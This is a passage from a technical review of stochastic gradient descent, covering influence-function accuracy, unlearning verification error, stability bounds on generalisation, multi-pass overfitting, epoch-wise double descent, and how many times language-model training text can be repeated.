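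After long training, the product formula approaches the inverse Hessian. Suppose an example pushes with the same strength at every step along a direction of curvature c. After T steps, the accumulated effect is proportional to (1 − (1 − ηc)^T)/c, which approaches 1/c. For the regression, with c = 0.5 and 480 steps, the two are equal to within a few millionths, and the measured errors are similar too. With 30 per cent of the data removed, the product formula had an error of 0.210 and two inverse-Hessian methods had 0.247. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse is 1,000, but 320 steps at η = 0.05 produce only 15.9, so the network has not trained for nearly long enough to move as far as the inverse predicts. With 20 per cent removed, the inverse-Hessian methods had errors of 1.78 and 3.12 on the network, against 0.68 for the product formula. Their accuracy also varied greatly with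 the choice of removed examples, which fits earlier findings by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues that such estimates, called influence functions, are fragile in deep networks.

### What happens when a formula ignores later steps

The error can also rise on a convex loss when the formula for predicting the retrained model is too simple. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call the same distance to the retrained model the verification error. They expand SGD in a Taylor series and derive a method that takes little compute and depends only on the initial weights. Its error consists of the terms of the expansion that it leaves out.

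The error can grow quickly when every factor I − ηH in the product is replaced by I. If s steps follow a use of the example, the first neglected term, as a fraction of the predicted effect, is about ηs times the curvature. Averaged over a run of T steps, the fraction is about ηT/2 times the curvature. In the regression's flattest directions, where the curvature is 0.5 and η = 0.05, the neglected term is as large as the predicted effect after 80 steps, or two and a half epochs. The simplified formula keeps the example's pushes at full strength, but they decay in the real run, so the formula's error grows with every epoch on a strongly convex loss. To limit the error, Thudi and colleagues add a penalty during training that restricts the overall change in the weights.

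How quickly old effects fade also determines how much of the training path a method has to follow. *LMCleaner* removes unwanted data points while a model is still training and follows their influence for only a limited number of steps. On the regression, ignoring everything older than five epochs would lose less than 2 per cent of each old effect. In a flat direction, where nothing fades, a truncated prediction loses the whole effect of older steps.

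Even a perfect formula for predicting the retrained model would have some error on a neural network. Thudi and colleagues point out that rounding differences alone can change the retrained model, which makes the verification error noisy.

For large networks, the error can still be small if the step size and the share of data removed are small. Qiao and colleagues trained a large image classifier on 50,000 pictures at a step size of 0.001, then removed 50 of the pictures. The predicted model was 0.06 from the retrained one, and their test accuracies differed by 0.01 percentage points. Ten more epochs of training on the remaining pictures, a common shortcut, gave a model with nearly the same accuracy but 2.21 from the retrained one. The prediction was worse when the same network was trained on a face-recognition task with only 984 pictures, where training was unstable. With 50 pictures removed,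 the predicted model was 0.31 from the retrained one, and its test accuracy was 9 percentage points lower.

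## Does more training raise the test error, and does convexity prevent it?

More training can raise the test error on both convex and non-convex models. On smooth convex losses the rise is gradual, and a step size that shrinks as the number of epochs grows can keep it small. On convex losses with kinks, a second pass over the data can undo the improvement from the first. In some neural networks the test error rises and later falls, while language models trained many times on the same small body of text mostly get steadily worse.

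### From the run gap to the generalisation gap

The run gap, the distance between two runs whose data differ in one example, limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Hardt and colleagues prove this using uniform stability. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two data sets that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most ε on every possible example. If no gradient is longer than G, moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most G times that distance, so ε is at most G times the expected run gap.

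We can see why stability limits the generalisation gap by replacing one training example z with a fresh example from the same source. The model trained on the altered data did not use z, so its expected loss on z equals the expected population loss. The original model did train on z, and its expected loss on z equals the expected training loss. Since the two data sets differ in one example, stability means these expected losses differ by at most ε, so the expected generalisation gap is at most ε.

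Multiplying the earlier section's bounds on the gap between runs by G gives a generalisation bound for each kind of loss. The non-convex bound balances the chance that SGD draws the changed example early against the growth of the gap after that draw. For losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most c/t at step t, it is of order T^(1 − 1/(Lc + 1))/n. The table gives the bounds for n = 50,000, G = L = 1, μ = 0.01 and batches of one example.

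| Loss and step size | Bound on the generalisation gap | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, η = 0.01 | 2G²/(μn) | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Convex, η = 0.01 | 2G²ηK | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Convex, step 1/t | 2G²/n × sum of the step sizes | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Non-convex, step 1/t | order T^(1 − 1/(Lc + 1))/n | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.126 |

As with the run gap, only the strongly convex bound stays the same however long training lasts. With a constant step size, the convex bound is useless after 100 epochs for a loss between 0 and 1. The two rows with step 1/t are a fairer test of convexity because they use the same step sizes. In those rows, the convex bound barely grows over 100 epochs, while the non-convex bound grows tenfold. The non-convex bound is also very sensitive to the smoothness constant L. With L = 9 instead of 1, it is 0.40 after one epoch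 and above 1 after three.

Hardt and colleagues found that real networks do better than these upper bounds. They trained pairs of networks on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. This distance and the generalisation gap often rose together, and halving the step size typically halved the gap. The distance could grow much faster if the changed example came at the very first step, which is consistent with the proof, where a late first encounter with that example limits the growth.

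### Overfitting on a bowl

A growing generalisation gap raises the test loss only when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. In the guessing model, the average test loss first falls and then rises. Here the source yields numbers with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the model trains on ten of them from w = 0, using all ten in every step with η = 0.1. The table gives averages over all the data sets that the source could produce.

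| Epochs | Excess training loss | Generalisation gap | Excess population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.049 |

The population loss is lowest after 12 epochs, then rises by about 40 per cent and levels off at 0.05 above the best possible. This happens even though the loss is strongly convex and full batches have no gradient noise. The loss rises because training moves w towards the average of the ten examples, which is typically about 0.3 away from the true mean. Early on, this also brings w closer to the true mean, but later it mostly reproduces the sampling error. With 100 examples, the best time to stop is after about 31 epochs, and training further raises the excess loss by only 4 per cent.

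So strong convexity caps the damage from overtraining without preventing it. For smooth losses that are merely convex, Hardt and colleagues combine their stability bound with a bound on the optimisation error. If SGD starts at distance D from the minimum of the training loss and returns the average of its iterates, the expected population loss exceeds the expected minimum of the training loss by at most

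(DG/√n) × √(2 + 1/K).

The factor on the right falls from 1.73 after one epoch towards 1.41 after many. More epochs therefore improve this guarantee, but by less than a fifth. The guarantee also requires a step size of D/(G√(nK(1 + 2K))), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

### When the second pass ruins the first

For convex losses with kinks, the outlook is much worse. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that from the end of the second pass on, the excess population loss in the worst case is of order

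1/(ηT) + η√T,

as long as the number of passes is at most n. After a single pass, SGD achieves an excess of order 1/√n with η = 1/√n, and no algorithm can do better in general. If SGD keeps this step size for a second pass, η√T becomes √2. The excess loss is then a constant that more data cannot reduce, no better in order of magnitude than not training at all.

A smaller step size reduces the excess, but even the step size that minimizes the formula, η = T^(−3/4), leaves an excess of order T^(−1/4). With n = 10,000 examples and constants left out, the excess is 0.01 after one pass and about 0.17 after two passes with the best step size for two passes. SGD would need on the order of n passes to get back to 0.01.

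In one construction, each example is a random set of directions in parameter space. The directions come from a fixed family of more than 2ⁿ, and each one belongs to any given example with probability 1/2. The loss on an example is flat near w = 0 and rises once w has moved far enough along a direction in the example's set. A particular direction is missing from all n training examples with probability 2^(−n), but the family is so large that at least one such direction exists with probability at least 1/2. Moving w far enough along a missing direction raises the population loss, because half of all new examples contain that direction, but it doesn't raise the training loss.

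The push towards the missing direction comes from a small extra term in the loss. This term has kinks, and at a kink several slopes are all valid gradients. During the first pass, w hardly moves, but its tiny changes record which examples SGD has seen. By the start of the second pass, the parameters contain a record of the whole training set, so the gradients can depend on it. The gradients then push w, a few coordinates at a time, towards a direction that no training example penalises.

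This can't happen during the first pass, because every example is new when SGD uses it, so the classical convergence proof applies directly to the population loss. In the construction, SGD's steps during that pass can't depend on which directions will be missing from the examples it hasn't used yet. Drawing examples at random instead of in passes only postpones the problem to about n log n steps, by which time SGD has probably used every example.

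A small generalisation gap does not explain why the first pass is safe. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also constructed a problem on which one pass with η = 1/√n brings the population loss close to optimal but leaves the *training* loss a constant above its minimum, so the two losses are far apart. Stability bounds, which limit this gap, only become informative from the second pass on.

The construction is a worst case with about 512 parameters per training example. Hardt and colleagues' bounds rule out this behavior for smooth convex losses. With D = G = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, they limit the excess loss to about 0.03 after two passes and 0.21 after twenty. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open the exact rate for smooth losses and whether their result extends to simpler settings, such as linear predictors with small weights. They also cite Ayush Sekhari and colleagues, who in 2021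 proved upper bounds for a variant of multi-pass SGD that uses a validation set.

### When extra passes help

In linear regression with noisy labels, extra passes can be worth almost as much as fresh data. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, asked how many times larger a data set would have to be for a single pass to match K passes, if SGD uses the best constant step size in each case. For strongly convex problems the answer is about K while K is much smaller than log n. Once K is much larger than log n, it levels off at

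(average curvature / (4 × smallest curvature)) × log n.

For a million examples and equal curvature in every direction, this is about 3.5. If the smallest curvature is a tenth of the average, it is about 35.

More passes can lower the noise floor because they leave time for smaller steps. Eventually the only error left is that of the exact least-squares solution, which further passes can't reduce. If the step size shrinks in the right way during training, the error after one pass is already within a constant factor of that solution's error, so further passes can gain much less. The population loss in this analysis never rises with K, but only because Yan and colleagues choose a new step size for each K.

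Larger gains are possible when a model can fit the population perfectly. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?*, studied non-convex squared losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which small gradients imply a small excess loss. One pass over n examples gives an excess population loss of order 1/n, and further passes lower it to order 1/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. Passes beyond about n do not improve the bound. With 1,000 examples, the excess loss falls from about 0.001 to about 0.000001, but this may take 1,000 passes.

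Their proof bounds the difference between the gradients of the training loss and of the population loss. Most of this difference is proportional to the remaining training error. As the error shrinks, the two gradients get closer, so following the training gradient also lowers the population loss. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the lowest population loss is zero, which rules out label noise, and that only a few training examples still have large errors after the first pass. With noisy labels, the gradients would differ even at the best parameters, as they do in the guessing model.

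In *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026) extended stability bounds to a variant of SGD that practitioners use, in which a matrix called a preconditioner rescales the gradient differently in different directions. They measured stability on average over data sets instead of in the worst case. For smooth, strongly convex losses and step sizes proportional to 1/t, their bound on the excess population loss after t steps on n examples has three terms, which scale as 1/t, 1/√(nt) and 1/n. More passes shrink the first two terms but not the third, so the bound falls to a level that depends on the amount of data. A poor preconditioner raises that level, and further training doesn't lower it.

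They proved a similar bound under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If n is large enough, the excess population loss is at most a multiple of the optimisation error plus a term proportional to 1/n.

Hardt and colleagues had suggested that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) showed that on smooth convex losses, momentum with coefficient β worsens the bound on the run gap by a factor of order 1/(1 − β)^(3/2) at most, which is about 32 for the common value β = 0.9. In long runs, the dominant part of the bound worsens by a factor of only 1/(1 − β), or 10 for β = 0.9, which is also the factor by which momentum enlarges the effective step.

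Their bound still grows with the number of steps. It contains the sum of the training losses during training, so it is smaller for a run that fits its data quickly. If the lowest possible population loss is not close to zero, a step size proportional to (1 − β)√n/T keeps the excess population loss at order 1/√n, however far training continues beyond about 1/(1 − β) epochs. The step size again shrinks like 1/K, as in the bound of Hardt and colleagues and, up to a logarithm, in the regression analysis. The sum of the step sizes therefore stays about the same, and additional epochs average out noise instead of fitting the peculiarities of the training data more closely.

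### Test error that rises and then falls again

The test error sometimes falls, rises as the model overfits, and then falls again with further training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Pierre Baldi and Yves Chauvin described it in 1991, and Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors later showed that it occurs in deep networks. They linked the second fall to the network's capacity, which grows with training until the network can fit more examples than its training set contains.

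*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2024) describes a rival explanation, which Reinhard Heckel, Fatih Yilmaz and others developed for linear models. A model learns some features faster than others. Each feature has its own curve of test error, which may fall and then rise as the model starts to fit noise. If the curves reach their lowest points at very different times, the total test error can fall, rise and fall again.

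A model with two parameters can produce this pattern. Suppose the training loss has curvature 1 in the first parameter, whose true value is 1, but noise in the training data puts the minimum at 1.5. The loss has curvature 0.01 in the second parameter, whose true value and training minimum are both 5. Gradient descent starts with both parameters at zero and uses the full data set in every step, with step size η = 0.1.

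| Epochs | Excess test loss, fast parameter | Excess test loss, slow parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| 50 | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.234 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| 3,000 | 0.125 | below 0.001 | 0.125 |

The test loss almost doubles between epochs 10 and 50, then returns nearly to its earlier level, while the training loss falls at every step. The loss is a convex quadratic with only two parameters, so this pattern can occur without non-convexity or a large model. Someone who stopped at epoch 50 would see ordinary overfitting, and someone who stopped at epoch 200 would see a plateau sloping slowly down.

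Olmin and Lindsten extended the analysis to two-layer linear networks, whose loss is not convex. There, how fast a feature is learned depends on how strongly it correlates with the output as well as on how much it varies in the data, which gives the curves further ways to separate. Borkar's explanation in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (2025), which he presents only as plausible, also relies on parts of the training process moving at two different speeds. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that fit this picture, since different learning rates for different layers can weaken the effect.

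In deep networks, researchers usually produce double descent by mislabelling some training examples. In an experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the wrong labels also removed the double descent. The network's internal features got worse while test accuracy was falling, and the wrong labels dominated the updates to its output during the recovery. *Forget Me Not* (2025) found that most of the examples the networks memorised during the recovery had correct labels, and that the test examples they newly got right often differed from the ones they had got wrong during the decline. The second fall in test error thus came partly from learning hard but genuine patterns, not only from reversing the damage.

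Factors other than wrong labels can also trigger epoch-wise double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found it in networks trained to classify simulated particle collisions. It appeared with 7 million events in unequal class proportions but not with 800,000 events in equal proportions. The paper suggests that the imbalance changes how fast the network learns each feature. But the data sets also differed almost ninefold in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the imbalance.

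On a non-convex loss, the test error after long training also depends on which minimum the run reaches. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, derived the exact behaviour of multi-pass SGD on one class of non-convex models as the number of examples and the number of parameters grow together. In their simulations, SGD could settle in minima that generalise differently from those reached by gradient descent with tiny steps. Their equations predicted this systematic difference, so it was not due to chance in the choice of batches.

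### How often can a language model reuse its text?

Developers of language models face the question in a practical form, because good text is scarcer than computing power. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed an influential formula in 2023. According to the version that Yan and colleagues quote, K epochs on n tokens are worth a single epoch on

n × (1 + R(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R)))

tokens, with R ≈ 15.4. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 times the original text, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 times. In this formula an extra epoch always helps at least a little, and its value doesn't depend on the size of the data set.

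Later measurements contradict both features. Yan and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on between 0.2 and 2 billion tokens for 100 epochs, with a constant step size. For about the first five epochs, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. They also measured when training for K epochs on the same text was only as good as 0.75K epochs of new text. Their fitted line puts this point at about 5.2 epochs for one billion tokens, and later for larger data sets.

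Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, ran a larger comparison, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 epochs. They also had runs on fresh text for every repeated run, so they could measure the value of repetition directly. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

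Among the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text, about a quarter ended with a *higher* test loss than that single epoch. No formula that converts repetition into extra data can describe these runs, because in such a formula the worst that repetition can do is nothing. Chai and Xiong instead add a cost that grows almost in proportion to

(K − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

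This explains why larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs on a fixed body of text. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for the model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for the one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number barely changed.

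With less training text, the test loss rises far above its minimum. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached their lowest test loss after about five epochs. By epoch 32 the loss was 2.7 to 2.8 nats higher, so the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token had fallen about fifteenfold. Replacing some tokens with random ones during training reduced the rise to 1.6 nats for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on a fortieth of the usual amount of text for its size reached its lowest loss at epoch 16. The loss then rose for the remaining 84 epochs without levelling off.

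Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found test error minima in between, after 9 to 14 epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens.

| Measurement | Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs at the lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 7.4 million | 134 million | 5.3 |
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 7.4 million | 336 million | 4.7 |
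| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 100 million | one fixed size | 9 to 14 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million | about 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 2 billion | about 4 |

The studies used different text and training recipes, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The recipe can matter as much as the number of repetitions. In Chai and Xiong's runs, repeating each portion of the text several times in a row, rather than spreading the same repetitions over the whole run, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

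Test loss can also rise in language models that fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting text from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this eventually happens at any model size and any amount of data. A minority of its runs showed double descent.

Yang and colleagues' explanation for the late rise doesn't depend on non-convexity. They analysed a model that passes its inputs through fixed random features and trains only the weights on top, so that its squared loss is convex. Several such models with different random features, trained on the same data, make errors that are partly shared and partly individual. If C is the shared part and V the part that varies between models, the average prediction of E models has a test loss of

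C + V/E.

When the number of parameters equals the number of examples and the labels have no noise, C stays bounded but V eventually grows like the square root of training time. Averaging more models therefore reduces the rise and makes it worthwhile to train each one for longer. When the ratio of parameters to examples is fixed at any value other than one, V stops growing.

Averaging also lowered the test loss of their language models, weakened its late rise and moved its minimum to a later epoch. For the same amount of computation, four ordinary models averaged together had a test loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide.
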